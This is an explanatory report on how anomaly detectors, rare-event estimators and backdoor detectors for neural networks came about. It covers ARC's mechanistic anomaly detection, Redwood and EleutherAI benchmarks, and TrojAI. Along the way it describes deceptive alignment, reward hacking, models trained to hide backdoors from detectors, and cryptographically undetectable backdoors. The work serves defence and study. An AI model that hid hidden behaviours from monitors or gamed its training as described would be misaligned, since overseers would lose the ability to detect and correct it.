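# Theory-first and empirical-first routes to working anomaly detectors and rare-event estimators

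## What the question asks and how origins are traced

Anomaly detection and rare-event estimation are branches of statistics that deal with things that seldom happen. An anomaly detector flags inputs on which a system works differently from usual. A rare-event estimator estimates the frequency of failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Engineers have long used both on machinery and production lines. People who work on AI safety now want them for neural networks, since a model can pass every test its developers run and still fail badly on an input the tests didn't include.

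Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has tried to derive such tools from a general theory of "heuristic arguments", reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. Other groups have tested candidate methods on neural networks and kept what worked, or borrowed statistical methods that predate neural networks. The record only partly settles which route has produced more working tools, because most tools have several origins. The answer matters to funders because ARC's theory aims at something much larger than a good detector, and if ARC doesn't reach that goal, useful side products may be most of what the funding bought.

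### Detectors and false alarms

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave the textbook example of a detector in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. Nobody at a widget factory can define a bad widget, but the average widget is good, so the staff measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This procedure appeals for AI because it needs no list of defects, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can go wrong.

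For a neural network the measurements are usually activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on its way from input to output. One common way to turn them into a detector is a probe: a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off, that researchers train on labelled examples of normal and abnormal inputs. Mahalanobis distance needs only the normal examples. It measures how far a new set of activations x lies from the mean μ of the normal ones, scaled by how much the normal ones vary in each direction:

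D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of activations varies together. If the activations were uncorrelated, the formula would count standard deviations along each axis and combine the counts by Pythagoras's theorem. The formula improves on the factory's rule by accounting for correlations. If long widgets are usually heavy, a widget that is slightly long and slightly light may pass on both measurements and still be very odd.

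Both methods produce scores, and researchers usually measure their quality with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC does not account for how common anomalies are, so it can make a useless detector look excellent.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of anomalies, raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs, and faces one anomaly per million inputs. A million inputs then bring, on average, 0.99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. About one flag in 10,000 is real. In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and anomaly rate r, the share of flags that are real is

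dr / [dr + f(1 − r)]

If one input in a hundred were anomalous, half of the inputs flagged by the same detector would be real anomalies. Its AUROC would still be nearly perfect, at about 0.9995, if the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both followed bell curves of equal width.

Ten thousand false alarms per million inputs may be acceptable if each flag only triggers a second automatic check, but if a person spends five minutes on each, the review takes more than 800 hours per real anomaly. Raising the cut-off helps, and in the bell-curve case it helps a lot. At one false alarm per million inputs, the detector would still catch about 46% of anomalies, and roughly one flag in three would be real. But that result depends entirely on the far tails of the scores, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that language-model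 activations have heavy tails full of outliers. Heavier tails mean more false alarms at the same cut-off.

Xu sketched a different way to lower the false-alarm rate, which is to record everything the system does on a million trusted inputs as accepted behaviour and flag anything new. A harmless behaviour much more common than one in a million would already be on the list, so false alarms should occur on about one input in a million. This estimate is somewhat generous. It holds for any single harmless behaviour, but a system may have thousands of rare ones, and the chances of seeing each for the first time add up. The argument also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. Xu's example of this assumption failing was a model whose training data included only dates before 2023 and which is then given the year 2024.

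### What sampling costs

Suppose someone wants to know how often a chatbot, given random prompts of some kind, produces one particular dangerous answer. The obvious method is to run it N times and count. If the true probability is p, the expected count is pN, and the actual count typically differs from that by about √(pN), so the relative error is about 1/√(pN). For p = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10%, pN has to be 100, which means 10⁸ runs. An event ten times rarer requires ten times as many runs for the same relative error, and halving the error requires four times as many.

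If an event has probability p, far fewer than 1/p runs will almost always produce a count of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), both at ARC, observed in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. To get reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, they used 2³² runs (about 4.3 billion) for each combination of model and input type. They allowed the methods under test 65,536 runs. Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest events. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives an error of nearly 50%. The models were toy models with at most four layers.

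A failure that rare can still matter. Parulekar and Liu argue that, at scale, even unlikely failures eventually happen. A service that handled a billion prompts a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure a thousand times a day. Wu and Hilton worried more that the inputs would change, since a prompt that almost never comes up by chance can become common once somebody discovers it works as a jailbreak.

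The standard statistical remedy is importance sampling, which draws more samples from the region where the rare event is likely, then reweights them so that the estimate stays unbiased. This works if one can find that region, but if the search fails, the estimate is zero again.

### Estimating without samples

The alternative is to reason about why the event should be rare or common, as number theorists have done for a century. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which set out ARC's programme, begins with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 17 and 19 that differ by two. The question is how many such pairs there are up to a large number N.

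The prime number theorem gives the chance that a random integer up to N is prime: about 1/ln N. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to work out. But with no information about how the two events are related, the natural guess is to treat them as independent and multiply. That gives 1/ln²N, and so about N/ln²N pairs. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the guess comes to roughly one pair. (There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Over a short stretch luck matters.)

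A missed connection between the numbers is a bigger worry than bad luck. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs of primes, continuing forever, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate left out the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Once that is included, the estimate for pairs beyond 2 and 3 drops to zero.

For twin primes, the same connection works in the opposite direction. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other primes lower the estimate a little, and *Are There Infinitely Many Primes?* (2007) builds up the whole correction prime by prime. The probability that p divides neither of two random numbers is (1 − 1/p)². For x and x + 2 it is 1 − 2/p, because an odd prime p can never divide both. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5, and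 values closer to 1 for larger primes. The product of all these ratios and the initial 2 is about 1.32, so the corrected estimate is about 30% above the first guess.

This is a heuristic argument as the term is used here, an estimate that assumes independence wherever nobody has pointed out a connection and changes when somebody does. It takes far less work than a proof, which has to exclude every connection that anyone might have overlooked. In September 2026 mathematicians still could not prove that there are infinitely many twin primes. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), the best result was that some gap between primes no larger than 186 recurs infinitely often, a bound OpenAI reached with its model GPT-6 Astra.

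Christiano and colleagues at ARC credited the rule to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had stated it in a 2012 blog post, and cited Harald Cramér's 1936 random model of the primes. They added the problem of writing a program, a "heuristic estimator", that takes any formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess without accepting spurious arguments. They listed six properties such a program should have and knew of none that had all six. The candidate they worked out themselves, cumulant propagation, sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square, which cannot be negative.

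A small logic circuit from the same paper applies the idea to computation. The circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. If every gate's inputs are treated as independent, each AND gate is on with probability 3/8, so the output is 1 with probability 30/64, or 47%. The true probability is 25%. The two AND gates share an input, so they tend to be on together, and including this in the argument would lower the estimate. A neural network is also a long chain of simple operations, but it has vastly more of them and uses real numbers instead of bits.

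ARC wanted such arguments for networks because the existing ways of learning about a network all seemed limited. Developers mostly run a model on many examples, which Christiano and colleagues thought a poor guide to very rare failures, unfamiliar kinds of input, and cases where a model gives the expected answer for an unexpected reason. Interpretability research looks for explanations that a person can follow, and these may not always exist. Formal verification looks for proofs, which may be too much to expect even for simple properties of small networks. A computer could check a formal heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the argument would stay open to revision. It might also be much faster than sampling. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits a short argument is enough. These possibilities led to ARC's interest in both rare-event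 estimators and anomaly detectors. An argument about how a failure could arise might give its probability. An explanation of a model's normal behaviour might make it possible to detect when that explanation no longer applies, which is the idea behind ARC's detection proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano and colleagues described neither application as straightforward.

### Two routes and four contributions

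A method is theory-first if somebody derived it from a general theory before anyone had shown that it works on a real system. It is empirical-first if somebody found or chose it by testing candidates on systems, even if theory came later. The labels describe how a method came to its current use. Mahalanobis distance, for example, dates to the 1930s and has good theory behind it, but a team that picks it because it beat five other scores on a benchmark has worked empirical-first. Many methods in this field rest on older theory from classical statistics or the simulation methods of physics. That theory does not draw on heuristic arguments, so evidence that it helps is not yet evidence for ARC's theory.

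"Where did this tool come from?" also combines at least four questions: who stated the problem, who supplied the method, who showed that it works, and who put it into use on real traffic or real decisions rather than in a published experiment. Each may have a different answer.

In research on rare outputs of language models, the problem statement and most of the methods have different origins. Wu and Hilton formally stated the problem for language models, though they noted that Webb and colleagues had considered it for computer vision in 2019. Wu and Hilton then compared importance sampling with methods that came out of ARC's thinking and treat parts of a model's activations as independent. Importance sampling did better. Two years later, Parulekar and Liu, at Johns Hopkins University, took over ARC's problem statement and much of its test bed, but adapted their method from adaptive multilevel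 splitting, an existing technique that breaks one very unlikely event into a series of likelier steps. ARC therefore gets much of the credit for stating the problem, while most of the credit for the methods goes to statisticians who were not working on language models. Both papers tested their methods on small transformers, far from any product, so they don't yet show any practical use to credit to either group.

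The origins of detection methods are no clearer. One standard test problem is to catch inputs that set off a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave while it acts normally on all other inputs. Paul Christiano wrote in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that he had first met this problem in papers by Denain and Steinhardt and by Du, Jia and Song, and guessed that it was older. He described his main addition as a reason for people worried about catastrophic AI failures to care about the problem. He also expected many groups to work on such problems for reasons unrelated to ARC.

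That expectation makes credit hard to assign even where the dates are clear. If other groups would have built the same detector anyway, ARC's statement of the problem may have changed little except who paid attention to it. If they took up the problem because ARC had posed it, counting only methods will miss what the theory contributed. A similar dispute arose in the 1960s, when two American studies, Project Hindsight and TRACES, reached nearly opposite conclusions about the practical value of basic research, partly because they counted different things.

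## Mechanistic anomaly detection and its tests on small language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the clearest example of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contributing by stating a problem. Writing for ARC, Christiano published the idea in November 2022, when ARC had a rough theory of heuristic arguments but no detector. Over the next three years, researchers elsewhere built test problems and tried more than twenty detectors on them, none of which used a heuristic argument.

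### The diamond and the cameras

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and a neural network accurately predicts what the cameras will show. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a security plan. But the network may predict the same picture of a safe diamond whether the diamond will be safe or a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. A network that predicts this well presumably represents the difference somewhere in its activations, and ARC calls the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

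Christiano's plan starts with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. In these cases, the network predicts millions of pixels that agree across cameras and stay steady over time. The next step is to explain how the network's weights produce that pattern. If the network simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and the cameras keep picking up light reflected from it. When the diamond appears safe on a new input, the system checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps in a fake between two video frames, the picture doesn't change, but the cameras are no longer picking up light from the same arrangement of atoms. The explanation fails, so the system flags the input.

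The same plan works in principle for any number f(x) computed from a model's output. On trusted inputs, f varies around an average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector should determine how much of the gap f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for. The widget inspectors in Xu's example look for odd widgets, but this detector should flag an input only if the model handles it in an odd way, even if the input itself looks ordinary. Christiano hoped that this would help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal, and stops once it is in use. The same parts of the network might produce both the good and the bad behaviour, but for different reasons.

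Christiano acknowledged that several steps could fail. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. Its own candidate was heuristic arguments, though he thought that causal scrubbing, a method from the non-profit Redwood Research for testing hypotheses about how a network works, might do as well. ARC also needed a rule for deciding whether an explanation of average behaviour covers a particular input. Each of these two problems took up about a third of its research. Even if both were solved, Christiano thought, finding the explanations inside a large network would be quite difficult and might be beyond any method.

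He did sketch a rule for single inputs. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted data. A little tampering may have slipped into those data, but no more than a share ε of the cases. Any set of reasons S is then "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly everything:

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

For a new input, the detector looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the prediction. If that set explains none of it, the detector flags the input.

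Suppose ε is 1%, so a set of reasons must explain at least 99% of trusted cases. The diamond appears safe in those cases for one of three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (97%), guards stopped a thief (2.5%), or tampering went unnoticed (0.5%). A set without tampering still explains 99.5% of cases, so the detector flags an input where tampering is the reason. A set without the guards explains only 97.5%, so a plan that relies on guards passes. But if guards had accounted for just 0.8% of trusted cases and the absence of thieves for 98.7%, a set without the guards would explain 99.2%, and the detector would flag a good defence.

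Christiano regarded this as a severe problem, because people want a capable AI to find new solutions. His tentative remedy was to add a pressure plate under the diamond and ask why the plate and the cameras agree. They agree because the diamond is safe, whether thieves stay away or guards stop them, but with tampering they agree for some other reason. Whether this would work depended on details of the explanations that ARC didn't yet have.

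### A version for experimenters

Christiano wanted experiments alongside the theory, and he suggested test problems besides backdoors. In one, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, and the task is to tell whether the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or from its prediction that the character wouldn't know the fact. Another uses Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world, where two sensors may fire in sequence because one moving pattern crosses both or because two patterns happen to arrive at the right times.

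In 2024 Erik Jenner, a researcher outside ARC, described the common setup of such experiments in a form that requires no theory of explanation. The setup consists of a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model works normally, and a test set that mixes normal and anomalous inputs. The detector may learn from the trusted inputs and perhaps from an unlabelled mixture, but never from labelled anomalies, since that would make the task ordinary classification. Any method that gives anomalous inputs higher scores than normal ones is a candidate.

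Jenner reached this through interpretability. Suppose researchers have found the parts of the network that produce the diamond's picture on trusted inputs, and have worked out what each part does. When a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, some other part of the network drives the prediction. Noticing this requires only a list of the parts that normally matter, not an understanding of what they do. Much cruder summaries can therefore also work, such as a bell curve fitted to the activations on trusted inputs. Jenner thought such methods rather unprincipled but likely to be hard to beat. He expected heuristic arguments to inspire experimenters for the time being, not to compete on benchmarks.

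He also pointed out that the difficulty depends on the trusted set. If it covers nearly every kind of input the model will receive, the detector can reasonably flag whatever is unfamiliar. If people can check only easy cases, the detector has to treat hard but honest cases as normal, and it is unclear what would make it do so.

Two groups had already built tests of this harder kind in 2023, so Jenner's posts can't have prompted them. He did influence the later experiments by supplying one of the best scoring rules.

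### Redwood's tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a Redwood Research project, represents the vault in Python code. Each example is a short program in which a vault starts out holding a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" then act on the vault. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the list of contents includes a diamond. A network reads the program and predicts the measurements. In some programs, all three measurements match what a diamond would produce even though the diamond is gone, because a rock left behind is hard enough and rewritten functions return the expected shine and contents.

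The team wrote 29 simple action templates, which never lead to successful tampering, and 76 harder ones, which can. The trusted set consisted of 5,000 programs built from simple templates. Another 20,000 programs mixed both kinds of template, and in a tenth of these the measurements wrongly indicated that the diamond was safe. The task was to distinguish these programs from those in which the diamond really was safe, without any true labels for the mixed set.

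Three more datasets had the same structure. One consisted of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may decide to fool the auditor. Another was a contrived text-editing task. The last asked whether a computer function that passes its tests is actually correct. (A function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.)

The team mostly trained probes on a network that had already learned to predict the measurements. One probe learned to recognise programs whose measurements disagreed, on the theory that partly failed tampering resembles successful tampering in the network's internal activations. Another learned to tell trusted from untrusted cases with good measurements, in the hope that cases with faked measurements would look least like the trusted ones. Both probes beat simple baselines on the vault, the stories and the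 text task, but the baselines did better on the functions.

That order is discouraging because Roger and colleagues considered the functions their most realistic dataset and the vault their least realistic. But the failure on functions is hard to interpret, because the network may have contained little hidden information for a probe to find. It predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, against 0.97 for the vault's measurements. The team also used the true labels to decide which techniques to feature in the main results, which probably makes those techniques look slightly better than they are. The vault came from a 2021 ARC report, but the probes did not, and some of the other techniques resembled existing defences against backdoors and misleading correlations.

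### Alice and Bob

The other test bed came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built twelve datasets of two-choice questions, each with a correct answer and an answer from a plausible but faulty rule. They then trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and by the faulty rule when it contained Bob. For example, Bob says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city, and he decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by looking for words like "not" and "never". They trained each of eight base models on each dataset separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

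Bob is useful for this purpose because he is often right. A quirky model can give the same correct answer for a good reason or a bad one, much as the vault's cameras can show a safe diamond for either kind of reason.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of the network to predict the answers to Alice's easy questions. The probes gave each prompt a list of numbers, one per layer, and the detector scored a new prompt by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from those for Alice's easy questions. The detector's average AUROC for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 across seven kinds of probe. The AUROC was close to 1 on most tasks. The exceptions were capitals, book authors and science questions, on which the models had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob.

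However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging any unfamiliar name. In a first research update, EleutherAI fixed this by using sixteen names in Alice's role and sixteen in Bob's. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice names and only the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test prompts used other names and the hardest quarter. The original detector did significantly worse on this version, so the team tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights.

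Some detectors used raw activations. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one part of the network gave its average output instead of its actual one. Attribution is closer to Christiano's idea of a reason, because it measures which parts matter for the answer, but it didn't improve detection on average. Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the best attribution detector.

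Those detectors learned only from trusted prompts, a setting the team called "online". In an "offline" setting, detectors could also use the unlabelled test prompts, and the best average rose to 0.94. The detector with that average used quantum entropy, the scoring rule that EleutherAI credited to Jenner, who had based it on an earlier backdoor defence. It rescales the activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most. This works well if the anomalies form a cluster, because a cluster stretches the data towards it. A failure that happens only once would not form a cluster, but Bob's mistakes probably do, because those on each task all come from one rule.

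Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On the implication task, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations scored 0.57, barely better than guessing, while several attribution detectors scored above 0.9. On the task of judging whether a review is positive, attribution did worse than guessing. Combining activation and attribution features did not improve results significantly.

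### A second model

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model of similar size, for a final check. EleutherAI reported the results in a second update, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later published them in full in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table gives the AUROC of the best online detector on each task, with scores combined across layers.

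| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

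These figures overstate how well the detectors would do in practice. No single detector was best on every task, and choosing the best one for each requires knowing which prompts are anomalous. Even so, Llama's results on the tasks without arithmetic are poor. On implication, hemispheres and science questions, Llama never properly learned Bob's rule, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also flawed, because nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". But on city population, Llama did behave differently for Bob, and the detectors still did little better than guessing.

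The perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because detectors could separate Bob's prompts from Alice's almost perfectly on modular addition even though Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for it. The detectors may have been picking up on the kind of character in the prompt, whether or not it changed how the model reached its answer.

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained most of the pattern. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts at some layer, and V is the total variance of the activations there, the separation is

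|μ_A − μ_B|² / V

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well where the separation between Bob's prompts and the others was below 0.01, and few that did badly where it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Separation plausibly explains the results, since a distance-based detector needs the two groups to lie apart, but a user can't compute it without already knowing which prompts are Bob's. The team tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute, but it was only weakly related to separation (R² of 0.21), so a user would get no warning that the detector had stopped working.

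More elaborate features made little difference. The team tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a small number of active features, and normalising flows, which transform them into a simpler distribution. Both performed very similarly to Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Across tasks and layers, scores from one autoencoder method had a correlation of 0.99 with those from plain Mahalanobis distance. The correlation was 0.60 for an attribution method, so attribution carries some separate information, though nobody found a good way to use it. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues, whose work Open Philanthropy helped fund, concluded that such detectors might be useful where little is at stake.

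They also reported that many of the methods came from the established field of outlier detection. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, dates from 2000. Subedar and colleagues had used a version of the activation-based Mahalanobis detector on image models in 2019. Attribution patching came from interpretability research, and using it for anomaly detection seems to have been EleutherAI's own idea. ARC supplied the problem and much of the reason for working on it, but none of these scoring rules. The disappointing results therefore count against detectors based on activations and rough attribution, but they don't test heuristic arguments, which nobody had managed to turn into a detector for these models.

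### Detectors published in 2026

The strongest later result uses a tool from the 1970s. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, took the problem from Christiano and Xu and the method from influence functions, which statisticians developed to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model. Their detector makes many small random changes to a model's weights w, keeping the model close to its trained state, and records how the loss ℓ on each input rises and falls. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts an answer. Here it is the answer the model itself gave, because nobody knows the right one.) Inputs that rely on the same mechanism should rise and fall together. The score of a new input x is its average correlation with the n trusted inputs z₁ to z_n:

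score(x) = (1/n) × sum over i of corr[ℓ(z_i; w), ℓ(x; w)]

A low score means no trusted behaviour explains the output well. This resembles what Christiano asked for, but the supporting theory concerns the curvature of the loss. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would expose it.

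In tests on language models with backdoors, the detector scored at least 0.987 when the trigger was a fixed code word. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.78 and 0.97, improving as the backdoor became more firmly established. On a subtler backdoor, which was triggered when the user's biography described a software engineer, the new detector scored 0.98, Mahalanobis distance 0.55, and the best of the other methods 0.76. The detector also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from Mahalanobis distance. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker would train the model to fool the new detector instead, which this experiment did not test. On EleutherAI's quirky models, the method separated prompts by character as well as by answer.

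The detector's main drawback is that it is slow. It takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with two billion weights, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based methods, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one high-end graphics processor about 139 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to check whatever it flags.

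Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, study a related task in which an auditor receives a finished model and doesn't know what to look for. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. Prompts on which the two models still differ are therefore worth examining.

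One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. The gap was about 200 standard deviations above the ordinary level on triggering prompts and about four on near misses. For a model triggered by a code word, the gap was smaller, about 15 standard deviations. The auditor still needs prompts that are fairly close to the trigger, and the researchers had added a few groups of such prompts to the test pool by hand. Their method builds on research into how similarly different models represent the same text, and does not draw on heuristic arguments.

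### ARC's view in 2026

By then, ARC had largely moved on to estimating how networks behave on average. In a 2026 post for ARC about its plans, researcher Michael Winer listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. He thought the idea made sense in plain English, but wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He couldn't say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. The problem of applying an explanation to a single input, which had taken up a third of ARC's research in 2022, therefore still had no precise statement.

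Winer was giving his own view, and he said many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He also thought a working version would still be very valuable, because it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. But ARC had mostly set the work aside while it tried to understand why models perform well.

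## Backdoor detectors from robust statistics and from experiment

Backdoor detection, unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, had a precise theory early on. Researchers built the first backdoors into image classifiers in 2017, and within two years there was one detector derived largely from statistical theory and another based mainly on experiments. ARC later proved theorems about which defences are possible.

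Backdoor detection can refer to several tasks. A developer may want to find the poisoned examples in a training set. A company that downloads a finished model may want to know whether it contains a backdoor and what the trigger is. An operator may only need to detect the trigger when someone uses it. A proof that one of these tasks is impossible may not rule out the others.

### Spectral signatures

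Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, took on the developer's job. In the attacks they studied, a training set contains some mislabelled images that all carry the same small mark, such as one odd pixel. The trained network handles ordinary images correctly but puts marked ones in the class the attacker chose. The defence has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
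2. Run the training images of each class through the network and record the activations R(x) at a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average R̄, and find the direction v along which the activations vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction: score(x) = [(R(x) − R̄) · v]².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest plausible number of poisoned ones, and train again from scratch.

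Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and Δ is the gap between the average activations of the clean and poisoned images. The covariance matrix of the whole class is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along the line between the two averages. If it is large enough, v points roughly along that line and the poisoned images get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that this happens when

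|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Some cut-off then exists that fewer than a share ε of the clean images exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall below. With 5% of the class poisoned, the averages must lie about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1%, about 24. The team did not try to find the smallest constant that would do in place of 6, so the real requirement may be milder. But rarer poison always needs a wider gap.

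The proof came from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when somebody has corrupted part of the data. Jerry Li, the second author, had helped develop efficient robust methods for high-dimensional data in 2016, and the paper describes its own techniques as more or less implicit in that literature. The team could not prove mathematically that a neural network would separate the two groups widely enough, but found that out by experiment. The method failed on raw pixels because clean images vary too much. Late layers amplified the mark, presumably because it is a strong clue to the label. The team also chose which layer to use by trial.

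The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The team added 250 or 500 poisoned images. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 attacks in the main results. In the worst case, it left 57 out of 250. Even then, the retrained network put marked images in the attacker's class less than one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data did.

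The method raises many false alarms. As written, the algorithm removes images from every class because the developer doesn't know which one is poisoned. With 250 poisoned images in one class, it discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them harmless. Losing some good training images matters little, but an operator could hardly use a detector that blocked 14 honest users for every attacker.

The proof also does not help when poisoned and clean images lie close together inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that has this effect. In its tests, 100 of 800 images were poisoned and the spectral method was allowed to flag 135. For most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images, while flagging at random would have caught about 17.

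### Neural Cleanse and the TrojAI competitions

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, examines a trained model and needs no poisoned examples. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model put any image in that class. This should take a fairly large change in a clean model, but a small one can be enough if the model has a backdoor. A class with an unusually small change is therefore suspect, and the change itself is a guess at the trigger. Researchers call this general approach trigger inversion. The reasoning is plausible, but the main support for the method was that it worked in tests.

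The largest comparison of such methods came from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The first round covered image classifiers, and later rounds added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, by 2024, large language models.

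*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two approaches that the teams settled on, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models for which the team had reference examples, but the traces of a backdoor were weaker in large models. Trigger inversion takes far more computation, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew.

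Detectors that scored well on one set of models often did worse on others. They overfitted to the models in a particular round, and many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work. In one language-model round, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors fired less reliably, and in the worst case AUROC fell to roughly chance. In an earlier question-answering round, though, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

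Even a clean classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans and report that they often led to false positives. These alarms are false if the detector is meant to find sabotage, but they still reveal a flaw that matters to a buyer who wants a safe model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

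While TrojAI was running, cryptographers proved that some backdoors would evade any detector such a competition could produce. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave two main results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The first applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A defender who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor.

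The second result covers a defender who can read the weights and the training data, in a simpler kind of learning where the computer draws random features and then fits weights to them. An attacker who controls only the random draws can plant a backdoor, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

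These results rule out an efficient inspection that could certify every finished model. They don't show that a language model trained in the usual way could hide a backdoor this well, since the second result does not cover such models. Other defences are also still possible. The same paper shows that, for sufficiently smooth models, a defender can disable a backdoor by altering the suspect model, without ever finding the backdoor.

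### ARC's game between attacker and defender

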